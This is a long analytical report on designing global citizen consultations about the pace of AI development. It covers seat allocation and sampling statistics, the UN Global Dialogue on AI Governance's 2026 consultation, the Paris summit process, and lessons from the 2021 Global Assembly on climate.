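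The results were more mixed for the real dropouts in the three American assemblies, where no method was always best. The two methods that imitated simpler approaches, including the duplicate panel, did worst for most numbers of alternates. The full method seemed to do best in one assembly, where its estimates fitted the people who left. In the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better, though only one person had left one of these assemblies. The researchers partly blame their data, which organisers had not collected for this purpose and which covered different traits in different places.

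Assos and colleagues prove that, with the graded score, errors in the estimates worsen the result at most in proportion to their size. A program that only checks whether a panel passes or fails can produce a much worse result after a tiny error.

Nobody has a comparable record of dropouts from world assemblies on AI, so the first organisers would do best to start with the version of the method that assumes equal dropout rates. The method also treats each dropout as an independent event, because panel members are strangers. That assumption fits a panel in Wisconsin better than a world assembly, where visa refusals, an internet shutdown or a government warning could remove every member from one country in the same week.

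The program also makes selection less fair because it picks alternates without a lottery. This may favour groups that are less likely to drop out and give dishonest volunteers another way to get onto the panel. Assos and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several nearly ideal groups of alternates, which would restore some randomness but make the panel somewhat less representative.

### A lottery for the whole world

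In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a hunt in which everyone prefers to cooperate but will give up if they expect others to abandon it. They argue that a shared slowdown needs verification and a witness credible to all parties. For an assembly to be that witness, the US and Chinese governments would both have to trust how it chose its members.

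There is no register of the world's residents to draw names from, so organisers can first draw places at random, with a town of a million ten times as likely to be chosen as one of 100,000, and then find people within each place. The Global Assembly on climate did roughly this in 2021. The draw of places is easy to check, but finding people often depends on a local partner who knocks on doors or asks around, and who may prefer people who seem articulate or easy to work with.

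About two billion people do not use the internet, and they are disproportionately poor. A consultation that invites people by email and meets online would exclude them. This could change the results, because people who have never used a chatbot may have quite different hopes and fears from people who use one every day, and a decision about the pace of AI development affects both groups.

Taking part can also be dangerous. A government might treat criticism of its AI policy, or contact with a foreign organiser, as disloyalty. Hiding members' names only partly protects them. If a report mentions a retired teacher from a country with only one seat, officials there can probably work out who she is. Organisers could publish members' traits by region instead of by country, and let anyone withdraw without giving a reason. They will still lose some of the people with the most to fear, and others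 will attend but hold back, so it would be wrong to take silence from a country where criticism is risky as contentment.

Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes an ideal that avoids some of these problems, in which in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible lead up to a global assembly. National organisers could recruit from whatever registers they have. But the essay says this would be the right approach if there were a few years to spare, which it considers doubtful.

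### Dividing 100 seats

If a world assembly allocates 100 seats by population, each seat represents about 82 million people. India would have about 18 seats, China 17 and the United States four. More than 170 of the UN's 193 member states would have less than one seat on average, including Canada, with about half a seat. Barbados, with some 280,000 people, would have one member in roughly every 300 assemblies. Together, the small island developing states would have less than one seat.

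Giving every region the same number of seats brings in more people from smaller regions than allocating seats by population. A compromise is to allocate seats in proportion to the square root of each region's population.

| Region | Seats by population | Seats by square root of population | Equal seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59 | 38 | 20 |
| Africa | 19 | 22 | 20 |
| Europe | 9 | 15 | 20 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 | 14 | 20 |
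| North America and Oceania | 5 | 11 | 20 |

The first column also gives each region's percentage of the world's population. If each region had the same number of seats, shared among its countries by population, the United States would have about 16 members, up from four under the population rule, and China about six, down from 17. A convener who chooses a formula because it is tidy could lose the support of one of the two governments whose trust the assembly needs most. It is safer to publish the formula, and the likely number of members from each country, before anyone knows how the members will vote.

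The argument for giving every person in the world the same chance of selection is that a catastrophe would kill an Indian farmer as surely as a Californian engineer. Any other rule gives some people's views more weight because of where they live. The weakness of equal chances is that two countries would supply over a third of the members, while whole groups of countries would have no member to describe their situation.

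Giving each state one seat would follow the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote. States would have to adopt and enforce any framework on AI, and a government may take more notice of an assembly that includes one of its own citizens. But the assembly would need 193 seats, and a resident of Barbados would be about 5,000 times as likely to be selected as a resident of India.

Others would give extra seats to the people most affected. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) calls for community assemblies linked to deliberation across borders. Its executive summary, republished by the Social Science Research Council, warns that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash unless affected people help to shape it. Kyi and colleagues go further, suggesting that historically marginalised groups may need to make some data decisions separately.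 But who is most affected depends on the risk. The people most affected by unemployment may be call-centre workers in Manila, while unsafe answers in a poorly served language most affect its speakers. Everyone has an equal claim if the risk is extinction, and patients also have a claim if new medicines would be delayed. Whoever allocates the extra seats is therefore deciding which risks count most, and should do so openly.

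For an assembly meant to produce reasons and conditions, the square-root rule with a few seats reserved for small states looks like the best of these options. The assembly can hold a discussion without strict proportion, but its members cannot consider a situation that none of them has lived through. The case for strict proportion is stronger when the convener wants to publish a percentage for the whole world.

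### Sampling 1,000 people

A convener that wants to estimate a percentage can survey more people and correct the proportions afterwards by weighting their answers. Suppose it draws 1,000 people at random, 200 from each of the five regions. Asians are 59 per cent of humanity but 20 per cent of this sample, so each Asian answer gets a weight of 59/20, or 2.95. The weights for the other regions, in the order of the table, are 0.95, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.25. One Asian answer counts as much as nearly 12 from North America and Oceania.

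Unequal weights make a result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the loss:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 200 × (2.95 + 0.95 + 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.25) = 1,000, and their squares add up to 200 × 10.03 = 2,006. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,006, or about 500. The convener has paid for 1,000 interviews but learned about as much about the world as a whole as it would have from 500 people drawn in proportion to population.

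The true figure should fall within the usual margin of error in 95 samples out of 100. This margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the effective sample size. For the world as a whole, the margin is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a proportional sample of 1,000. Within one region everybody has the same weight, so n is 200 and the margin is about 7 points. Two regions would have to differ by about 10 points before the convener could be fairly confident that they really disagreed.

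A proportional sample would give a better global estimate, but it would include only 50 people from North America and Oceania, so results for that region would have a margin of error of 14 points. Equal regional samples are worth using only if the convener plans to compare regions rather than just produce one figure for the world.

These margins cover only chance variation in who is selected. The real error may be far larger if most of the people approached refuse and those who refuse think differently from those who accept. Nobody should treat an assembly's vote as a poll either. By the same formula, the margin for 100 members would be about 10 points even with a perfectly random draw, and members vote after hearing evidence that the public has not heard. A convener can fairly report the vote as what a varied group of people concluded once they knew more.

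### What people need in order to take part

Assos and colleagues suggest that people drop out because of illness, failed childcare, sudden work commitments or transport problems, and that people with less money are less able to cope with these. Practical support therefore affects who is on the panel. The researchers did not test whether paying members or arranging childcare reduces dropout, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but such help would be aimed at the groups most likely to leave.

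Kyi and colleagues suggest travel funding, childcare and compensation for time off work, similar to what jurors receive. The first invitation should mention all of this support, because people who cannot afford a week without wages will otherwise decline before they hear about it. The amount is hard to set when participants come from different countries. A single global fee could be trivial in Zurich and several months' income in rural Malawi, where it might push people to accept a political risk they would otherwise avoid. Replacing local wages avoids that problem but pays people differently for the same work. One answer is to pay everyone the same modest fee and also cover each person's actual losses, including those of informal workers who have no payslips.

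Meeting online saves travel and helps people with limited mobility, and Kyi and colleagues add that it allows live translation. Online meetings are open to everyone only if the organisers lend devices, pay for data and provide a quiet place with reliable electricity. This could be a library or school, where a local helper can also deal with technical faults. Parents may still need childcare when they take part from home. Alternates need the same support as members, since they too must keep the dates free.

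Open calls rarely pay respondents or help them take part. This favours companies, which can assign a lawyer to respond during working hours, over people such as home care workers, who have to respond at night, unpaid. A convener that cannot pay every respondent could at least accept spoken answers by telephone and give community groups small grants to collect them.

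## Collecting input region by region

The organisers of an international consultation can seldom hear everyone in one place or in one language, so they usually hold separate rounds in or for each region and combine the results afterwards. The UN tried to do this before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

### How the UN prepared for Geneva

The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups meet once a year to exchange views, and two co-chairs then write their own summary, because the Dialogue is not a negotiation. On 31 October the Assembly's president appointed Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, as the first co-chairs. These two diplomats from small states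 did much of the convener's work, including proposing the themes and asking for written answers.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that the UN gave the process no new money from its regular budget, which left it dependent on voluntary contributions and existing organisations' staff. In January they advised the co-chairs to use regional consultations, open written submissions and hybrid meetings, all of which followed within months, and to set explicit targets for balance among participants.

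Without a budget, the co-chairs relied heavily on meetings that others were already holding. On 3 March, López encouraged the organisers of the STI Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on science, technology and innovation, to consider sessions on AI whose results could inform the preparations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance Co-Chairs remarks* (2026). MAP-AI, a network that had gathered views at events around February's AI summit in India, was among the organisations that spoke at an informal consultation on 18 March, according to Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Submits Oral Inputs to the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026). South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records that the co-chairs also wrote to stakeholders that day to ask for priorities and proposals.

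UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, held an invitation-only consultation on 17 April, both online and at its Paris headquarters. IRCAI (2026), an AI research centre in Slovenia that took part, reports that participants wanted practical results, room for practitioners and case studies, and a way to continue the work between the Geneva and New York sessions. They also asked the UN to bring out disagreements as well as agreements.

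Outside organisations held their own regional meetings. KAS, a German political foundation, organised three workshops in March and April with two partners from the Americas. The workshops, described in KAS's *Findings from the Workshop Series*, were for experts and practitioners from Latin America and the Caribbean, Europe and Canada. The three organisations publicised the findings as the Dialogue began, when the agenda was already settled.

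Official accounts differ on how long the consultations took. A UN press release that IT-Online reprinted describes six months from January, while the FAQ gives eight months. Both may be right, since about eight months passed between the co-chairs' appointment and the opening in Geneva. The FAQ lists thematic, regional and virtual consultations but doesn't give the number of meetings or their locations, so readers cannot tell how many meetings each region had.

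### What the questionnaire asked

The written questionnaire was open to anyone, including people with no invitation to a meeting. Respondents had about six weeks between the co-chairs' letter and the deadline of 30 April. Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, reproduces most of the questions in its own submission, and Davies, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, adds the last. After some details about the respondent, the form covered these points:

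- what would make the first Dialogue a success
- which of the resolution's seven themes were priorities for urgent action (up to four), and why
- which issues the themes left out
- how gaps in governance affected the respondent's country, region or sector
- what the Dialogue could do for international cooperation
- which existing initiatives it should build on
- how different groups could contribute, and in what format
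- whose voices were missing from global discussions, and how to include them
- which new formats would help people engage
- examples of policies or practices that work

The form allowed at most 300 words for each of nine open answers, or 2,700 words in all. This limit helps the people who read the results and small organisations that cannot have a lawyer spend a month on a response. But it leaves little room to explain a complicated position. The Centre for Communication Governance explained one of its priorities only by referring readers to two of its other answers. A respondent could say in 300 words that companies should wait before training a new model, but would struggle to add how the answer changed if other countries refused inspections.

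Half of the ten open questions were about the Dialogue itself. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the UN for this because the organisers did not assume that another forum would be valuable. That is fair, and a new forum probably needs to ask such questions once, but this left only a few questions about what AI does to people.

Neither the questions nor the seven themes mentioned the pace of development, so respondents who wanted to discuss it had to raise it under another heading. Some came close to doing so. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asked governments to agree on when to pause or prohibit the deployment of AI. Six digital rights organisations wanted "red lines" for unacceptable uses, according to GPD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission*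 (2026). The UN cannot tell from these remarks how many respondents would have supported a slowdown, because it never asked them.

### Who answered, and with what priorities

The FAQ counts 1,532 unique written submissions. An announcement at the opening session, included in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, put the figure at 1,600, perhaps because it included duplicates. According to Aneja and Gupta, more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. Asia and Africa were still underrepresented, since they have about 78 per cent of the world's people, but their share was unusually high for a discussion of AI governance, which wealthy countries have tended to dominate.

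The UN's own statement that submissions came from "all regional groups" is much weaker evidence of reach, because one submission from each of the five groups would make it true. States use these groups mainly to share out seats on UN bodies, and the Asia-Pacific group includes countries as far apart as Saudi Arabia and Tuvalu.

Many respondents were organisations with a position to promote. OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries that also sets principles for AI, recommended its own reporting framework and its catalogue of more than 1,000 tools. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association in Washington, wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments". GSA (2026), an alliance of groups from the global South, objected to treating companies and civil society together as "non-state stakeholders", because they do not have the same power or access. A report that grouped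 the CCIA and GSA replies as "stakeholder" views would hide their disagreement.

According to the press release, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop the skills, computing power and institutions that AI requires. Most other groups put safety first. The form asked people to choose up to four themes without ranking them, so "first" presumably means the theme that most members of a group chose. Still, a convener who heard only from governments would have concluded that capacity-building mattered most, and one who heard only from civil society might have missed how much governments wanted it.

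However, respondents did not all mean the same thing by the theme "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The Centre for Communication Governance listed it as a priority but asked the UN to look beyond frontier risks, such as nuclear and biological weapons, to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. In a count of priorities, its answer would look the same as that of a respondent who fears losing control of a superhuman system.

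More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for the process to continue after July. The press release presents this as a point of consensus. A third is a lot if people raised the idea without being prompted, but the views of the other two-thirds are unknown.

### What changed on the agenda

The UN says that the submissions helped to shape the agenda, and readers can roughly check this against its documents. The co-chairs published a draft agenda while the questionnaire was still open. It grouped the seven themes into four clusters and laid out both days (United Nations, *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*). On 20 May, the co-chairs sent invitations with revised cluster titles (United Nations, 2026). eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the final timetable.

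| Part of the agenda | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle of the cluster on opportunities | Societal, cultural and economic dimensions | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions |
| Subtitle of the cluster on safety | Responsible and interoperable approaches | Interoperability and compatibility of approaches |
| Title of the main plenary | Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches | Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches |
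| First morning, after the opening | Governments (one hour), stakeholders (one hour), scientific panel (one hour) | Scientific panel (one hour), governments (two hours), stakeholders (one hour) |

The titles of the other two clusters, on AI divides and human rights, did not change. Both new subtitles follow the wording of the resolution more closely than the draft did. This looks more like diplomats returning to language their governments had already accepted than a response to 1,532 submissions. The FAQ attributes the clusters to feedback from member states. The new plenary title puts the benefits of AI first, as governments said they wanted.

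Governments also gained an hour for speeches on the first morning. GPD and its partners had asked for an exchange between participants instead of one-way speeches, and Camelli and de Mooij had warned against two days of scripted national statements. Moving the scientific panel's report to the start was probably an improvement, since speakers could respond to it.

Submissions may have had more influence on each session's guiding questions and choice of speakers, which the UN settled later, but no official document connects a particular change with a particular submission. Invited participants seem to have contributed more directly. AUP's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says that two professors from the American University of Paris who joined the April consultation helped identify the main topics and draft the co-chairs' summary. According to IRCAI, that meeting already followed the four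 proposed clusters, so the professors presumably helped with topics at a more detailed level.

The co-chairs delegated each thematic discussion to a government and a stakeholder. The United Nations' *Co-chairs' letter* (2026) shows that Spain's digital minister led the human rights discussion with Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub Africa. This gave a few people from outside government a visible role, although the UN chose them from senior-level volunteers.

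The FAQ reports more than 3,000 participants in Geneva, with delegations from 163 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, citing the co-chairs, puts attendance at 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Four organisations, including the ASEAN Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry, helped selected people from developing countries attend. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* asks for help with visas next time, and for online and regional consultations to continue.

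Aneja and Gupta note that the United States government did not take part or played only a marginal role. American companies and associations could still submit written answers, so the UN heard from industry in the country that leads in frontier AI, but heard little from the government that could regulate that industry.

### Plans for New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the STI Forum. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed two new co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN opens a portal for written submissions and holds regional consultations before every Dialogue, according to its FAQ, so both should happen again before this one.

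The new co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The results will go into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue. Governments will be negotiating wording while the public consultation runs, and they may pay less attention to input that arrives after they have settled their positions.

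They also have less time, with 28 weeks between their appointment and the opening, compared with about 35 for the first co-chairs. If the UN again closes the written portal 67 days before the meeting, the deadline will be around 25 February. A question about pace would have to be translated and in the form by January at the latest.

### The consultation for the Paris summit

Five organisations worked with the AI Action Summit to consult citizens and experts, in separate strands, before the summit met in Paris in February 2025. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, ran the expert strand. Its partners were a research institute at the École normale supérieure, a technology policy centre at Sciences Po, the French Digital Council and Make.org, a company that runs online consultations. More than 10,000 citizens and over 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions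 and scientific organisations on five continents took part.

The Future Society lists five priorities that came out of the process:

- international scientific cooperation on AI risks, with a proper role for civil society and the global South
- shared safety standards, including a public report card on whether companies keep their commitments and clear thresholds for oversight
- education about AI, and an international task force on disruption to jobs
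- efficiency standards and a public ranking of AI systems by their environmental performance
- AI for public purposes such as healthcare, climate action and combating disinformation

Participants also preferred using AI where its value was clear and its risks manageable, rather than everywhere. This is the finding most relevant to the pace of AI development, though it concerns the use of AI more than how fast companies build it.

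Separate strands are a sensible design, because experts can work out how to implement an idea while citizens say whether they want it. The published summary loses much of this advantage by attributing most findings to "participants" or "stakeholders". A government could not tell from it whether 10,000 citizens or 200 experts asked for a company report card. The summary also says that input came from five continents but doesn't count the countries, so it could in principle have come from only five cities. The Paris organisers attracted many more people than the UN did, but the UN published its submissions, so outsiders can check who said what.

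### Two earlier models, and all four compared

The UN system had already held two large consultations on AI, each asking people to respond to a text. In 2020 a group of experts wrote a draft of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. That July and August, UNESCO invited comments online and held virtual meetings region by region with local co-hosts, while partner organisations ran workshops for citizens. The experts then revised the draft, and UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation in 2021.

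The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI started work in October 2023 and published an interim report that December. It took written comments until the end of March 2024 and met specialists and regional groups before finishing its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September. The report recommended the policy dialogue that became the Global Dialogue (IISD, *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

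| | UNESCO recommendation | UN advisory body | Paris summit | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | July and August 2020 | October 2023 to September 2024 | Completed for the February 2025 summit | January to July 2026, with written answers due by 30 April |
| Channels | Online comments on a draft, regional virtual meetings, citizens' workshops | Written comments on an interim report, expert discussions, regional meetings | Citizen strand and expert strand | Questionnaire; thematic, regional and virtual meetings |
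| Regions | A round in each UNESCO region | Meetings in several regions | Experts from five continents | Over half of written answers from Asia and Africa |
| Participants | Anyone online; invited officials and specialists; citizens in workshops | Organisations, individuals and invited specialists | More than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts | 1,532 written submissions, plus those at meetings |
| Published record | Successive drafts and the adopted text | Interim and final reports | Summary of five priorities | Written submissions and the co-chairs' summary |

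When regional rounds work from a shared draft, every region discusses the same sentences, and anyone can compare the versions afterwards to see what changed. But people who comment on a draft tend to accept its structure, and a region whose main concern is missing has to argue for a new chapter while others edit the wording. The UN partly avoided this in 2026 by asking open questions, although the co-chairs published their draft agenda before the answers were in.

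In a consultation on pace, a convener could first ask people in each region, in an open-ended question, what worries them about the speed of AI development, and then put a short list of specific options to all the regions. This takes two rounds in every region, which is probably the main reason conveners avoid it.

### What a regional round needs

A regional round starts with a local host, an organisation that recruits people, provides the room and interpreters, and is responsible for what happens there. A university or a network of community groups can do this better than an office in Geneva because it knows whom people trust. Davies cites an example from 2025, when the UK's Department for Education commissioned discussions about generative AI in schools. The organisers gave teachers a toolkit with guiding questions, the teachers ran the discussions in their own classrooms, and more than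 1,000 students took part within six weeks. This was one country with an existing network of schools, so the example doesn't prove that the same approach would work across West Africa. But regional rounds could divide the work in the same way, with central organisers supplying the questions and materials and local people running the meetings.

The Centre for Communication Governance suggests working through the national and regional branches of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed series of meetings on internet policy. These branches already exist, so using them is cheap, but they attract people who already follow internet policy. Aneja and Gupta want permanent regional hubs with the money and the mandate to shape the Dialogue's priorities over time. A permanent host would not have to rebuild its contacts every year, and participants could come back and ask what had happened to their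 last answers. It could also start inviting the same favored contacts every time. Having two co-hosts and replacing one at each round would limit that, as long as both are funded.

All regions need the same core questions in the same order so that their answers can be compared. The six earlier questions on waiting periods, inspection and acceptable harms could serve as the core, and each host could add two or three of its own. A Caribbean host might ask whether small states should have a say in the release of models they import, and a Kenyan host might ask about the people who label training data. These additions should come after the core questions, because people who have just spent an hour on data labelling may answer a question about the pace of AI development differently.

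Time zones are a simpler problem, but organisers still get them wrong. An online meeting at 13:00 UTC starts at 9 a.m. in Bridgetown, 4 p.m. in Nairobi and 9 p.m. in Beijing, but at 1 a.m. in Fiji. A repeat at 01:00 UTC suits Fiji and Beijing, and falls in the late afternoon in California. Two sessions are enough for nearly everyone, provided that organisers treat them equally and senior officials attend both, not only the one at a convenient time for Geneva.

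Finally, hosts need to keep their records in a shared format. For each point that participants make, the host could enter:

- the number of the question it answers
- the words in the original language, with a translation
- what kind of person made the point, and whether they live in a capital, another town or a rural area
- roughly how many people in the room agreed and disagreed
- the reason they gave

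The convener should provide this form before the first meeting, because a host cannot reconstruct disagreements from a two-page summary written a week later. The form also makes the regional records easier to merge. The UN's written form collected some of the same information in 2026, when it asked respondents for their region and type of organisation. The records of the UN's meetings are patchier. IRCAI's account of the Paris consultation, for example, lists the themes but not who raised them or who disagreed.

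### When a few organisations speak for a region

Regional rounds easily end up with the organisations that are simplest to invite, which usually have an office in the capital, staff who speak English or French, and experience of UN meetings. Their members may know a great deal about AI policy, but thirty of them in Nairobi cannot tell a convener what people across Africa think about the pace of AI development. The Centre for Communication Governance similarly complains that groups from poorer countries attend global forums but have little part in setting the agenda or framing the results. Aneja and Gupta add that power is unequal within countries as well as between them, so moving a meeting from Geneva to Delhi does not by itself bring in farmers from Bihar.

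Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns of a different danger, that African states will keep negotiating one by one with powerful blocs unless they arrive with a common position based on the African Union's AI strategy. This makes sense as advice to governments, because fifty-four separate opinions are easy to ignore and foreign partners can offer favours to some countries to split them from the rest.

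But governments negotiating a common position settle their differences privately before they speak, whereas a consultation is useful largely because it makes differences public. If a regional host edits its record to make the region seem united, the convener will not learn that, say, Nigerian software developers and Ethiopian teachers want different things. A region can still have both if the host publishes the full record first and governments then refer to it when they write their common position. Governments that dislike what their citizens said will be tempted to reverse the order.

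A convener can make overclaiming harder by asking each host to report how many people it heard, how many lived outside the capital, and which invitees declined. It can also require findings to refer to "participants in the Nairobi meeting" rather than "Africa". Davies recommends community organisations that can reach people who are offline or would never attend a formal consultation. These organisations need payment for this work, but in 2026 the UN had no new budget even for its own part.

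### When translation changes the question

About three billion people do not speak any of the UN's six official languages, according to the Centre for Communication Governance, which asked the UN to translate its public documents into more languages. Without those translations, the host has to explain the material in its own words, and participants in two countries may answer different questions.

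Even good translations can distort the key terms in a consultation on AI risk. English distinguishes safety, which is mostly about accidents, from security, which is mostly about attackers. The Spanish *seguridad* and the Chinese *anquan* cover both. A participant in Lima who tells a host that *seguridad* should come before speed may be thinking of criminals who use AI for fraud, while the analyst in Geneva records that she is worried about losing control of frontier models. In Swahili, *hatari* is the ordinary word for danger and often has to serve for risk as well. A question about how much risk people would accept can then sound like an invitation to accept danger, and fewer people will agree to it.

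Legal terms vary too. The Centre for Communication Governance notes that one country may classify an AI system as "high-risk" while another calls it "sensitive" or "critical". It wants the UN to develop a shared vocabulary so that regulators can recognise shared concerns while keeping their own laws. That would help officials, but developing it will take years, and most of the public will never learn it.

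In the meantime, it is safer to leave the abstract words out of the questions. A host could ask, "If testers thought there was a one in a hundred chance that a new model would help someone shut down a hospital, should the company be allowed to release it?" This is longer than a question about acceptable risk, but it includes a possible outcome and its likelihood, and both translate fairly well. For people who find probabilities hard to picture, an interviewer can talk about one model in every hundred instead.

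Translators usually check their work by back-translation, in which a second translator who has not seen the source text translates the new version back into the original language. If "safety" comes back as "security", the wording needs attention. Back-translation can miss words that are correct but sound odd in conversation, so the host should also ask five or ten local people to explain each question in their own words before the round begins. Machine translation is cheaper, but it tends to be weakest in the languages where professional translators are hardest to find.

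## Deliberation in small groups across countries and languages

Most people answer even a well-translated poll question quickly, without hearing anyone disagree with them. In deliberation, participants hear evidence and one another's views before they give a judgement. Someone who wants AI companies to wait a year before each release might settle for three months after talking to a person who needs a new drug. Someone else might still want the year, but now be able to explain why. Conveners learn from these discussions which arguments people found convincing and on what conditions they would accept a delay, which they can rarely learn from a poll.

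Deliberation takes far more time per person than a survey, so fewer people can take part. It can also distort opinions, for example if members defer to an expert or keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. Much of the international evidence on both points comes from a climate assembly held in 2021 and from three forums that Meta ran with Stanford University.

### One session from start to finish

Suppose 100 people from several dozen countries meet online to decide how long a company should have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Beforehand, they read or watch a short briefing in their own languages. They split into groups of about five, each with a facilitator who keeps time, encourages quieter members to speak and gives no opinion. A notetaker records what people say. Each group discusses the case for and against a wait, and agrees on two or three questions it cannot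 answer itself, such as how long testers took to find the faults in the last model.

All the groups then meet in a plenary, where experts who disagree with one another answer the groups' questions. Members return to their groups to discuss the answers.

The session can end with a questionnaire or a text. In Deliberative Polling, the method Stanford uses, people privately answer the same questions before and after the discussion, and they don't have to reach agreement. In a citizens' assembly, editors usually combine the groups' notes into a draft, members amend it, and everyone votes. Drafting lets members propose something the organisers never thought of, but it also puts them under more pressure to compromise.

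### The Global Assembly of 2021

In the autumn of 2021, 100 people spent 68 hours online over 11 weeks discussing how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". Civil society groups organised this Global Assembly around COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it using 48 interviews, surveys of members, transcripts and direct observation. The evaluators were partly insiders, since Curato chaired one of the Assembly's advisory committees and another evaluator took notes in a discussion group, but they reported many faults.

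The organisers first drew 100 points on the globe by lottery, using a NASA database of population density, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. The points fell in 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States. None fell in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, although climate change threatens these places more than most. Near each point, they looked for a community host, a local organisation that would recruit volunteers within 200 kilometres. This produced a pool of 675 people. A second lottery then chose one person for each point, so that the group resembled the world's population in gender, age, education and opinion on climate change. About a third of the members had left school before age 12 or never attended, and about a third did not consider climate change a global crisis.

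The choice of people was less random than the choice of places. Hosts were supposed to approach strangers, with at least two degrees of separation between host and member. Covid restrictions ruled out knocking on doors in many places, and a host in a Latin American city told the evaluators that recruiting in the street was too dangerous. Some hosts turned to friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances instead. In an assembly on AI, people who already know a campaigning organisation might be more suspicious of technology companies than their neighbours are, and quotas for age and education would not reveal the difference.

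Besides recruiting members, hosts translated materials, interpreted during sessions, lent tablets and kept their offices open at night for members without a reliable connection. One bought new clothes for a member who felt too badly dressed to appear on camera. Another supplied vitamins to a member who stayed up late for the sessions and rose early for work. Only two of the 100 members dropped out, according to the Global Assembly's guide for facilitators, although poorer and less educated people often leave national assemblies. The hosts' help was probably a large part of the reason, though nobody tested what would have happened without it. Members also relied on hosts for their payments. Curato and colleagues heard of a few who were never paid or had expenses withheld, and the Assembly had no independent body to hear complaints.

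Each member was due a stipend of $600, or $60,000 altogether. That was only part of the cost, because the Assembly also needed a support team of more than 50 people, a host at every point, and interpreters. A few members had to spend their stipend on equipment or a safe place to join from, so it was worth less to them than to others. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to her host and interpreter, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

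The members produced a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. They read out a draft at COP26 on 1 November, watched the conference, and approved a revised version by majority vote in December. Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that the draft called on governments and people to cut emissions drastically and limit warming to 1.5°C. Another main recommendation concerned ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, which campaigners want to make a crime. Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the Declaration influenced climate policy. They attribute this partly to the question, which was so broad that the answers did not fit any particular item under negotiation. An assembly asked how humanity should manage AI would have the same problem, but one asked who should inspect a waiting period could produce answers that negotiators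 can use.

### Experts, facilitators and polite agreement

Most members joined because they wanted to learn about climate change, and the evaluators are confident that they learned about it. They are much less sure how far members deliberated. Many members described the Assembly as a classroom, and one from Latin America was proud that the facilitator, whom they called the "teacher", had praised what they said. Observers saw some facilitators call on each person in turn for an answer during video calls, as a teacher might. A few facilitators gave their own interpretation of the evidence or revealed their own values.

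The organisers had tried to prevent this by giving facilitators a detailed script. The script probably limited how far any one facilitator could steer a group, but it may also have made the sessions feel more like lessons. Some facilitators read questions word for word without knowing why the organisers had chosen them. The evaluators recommend involving facilitators in planning the sessions, and placing a volunteer researcher in each group to look up facts so that the facilitator can concentrate on the discussion. Both ideas seem sensible, although neither has yet had a proper trial in a worldwide assembly.

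Experts influenced the Assembly before any member spoke. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, the nine-member Knowledge and Wisdom Committee chose the question and advised on the speakers and the reading. The committee concentrated on what the world could do in the next five years. In the groups that the evaluators analysed, members mostly talked about cleaner technology, regulation and the duties of rich countries. Nobody in these groups offered radical criticism of capitalism or denied climate change, even though a third of the members had not called it a global crisis. The committee's discussions had similar gaps.

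Curato and colleagues suspect that the committee's choices explain part of this pattern. But the views that dominated the Assembly also dominate UN climate talks, and some doubters may have changed their minds because the evidence was good. Others may never have been doubters, because many members felt they knew too little about climate change to answer the recruitment question properly.

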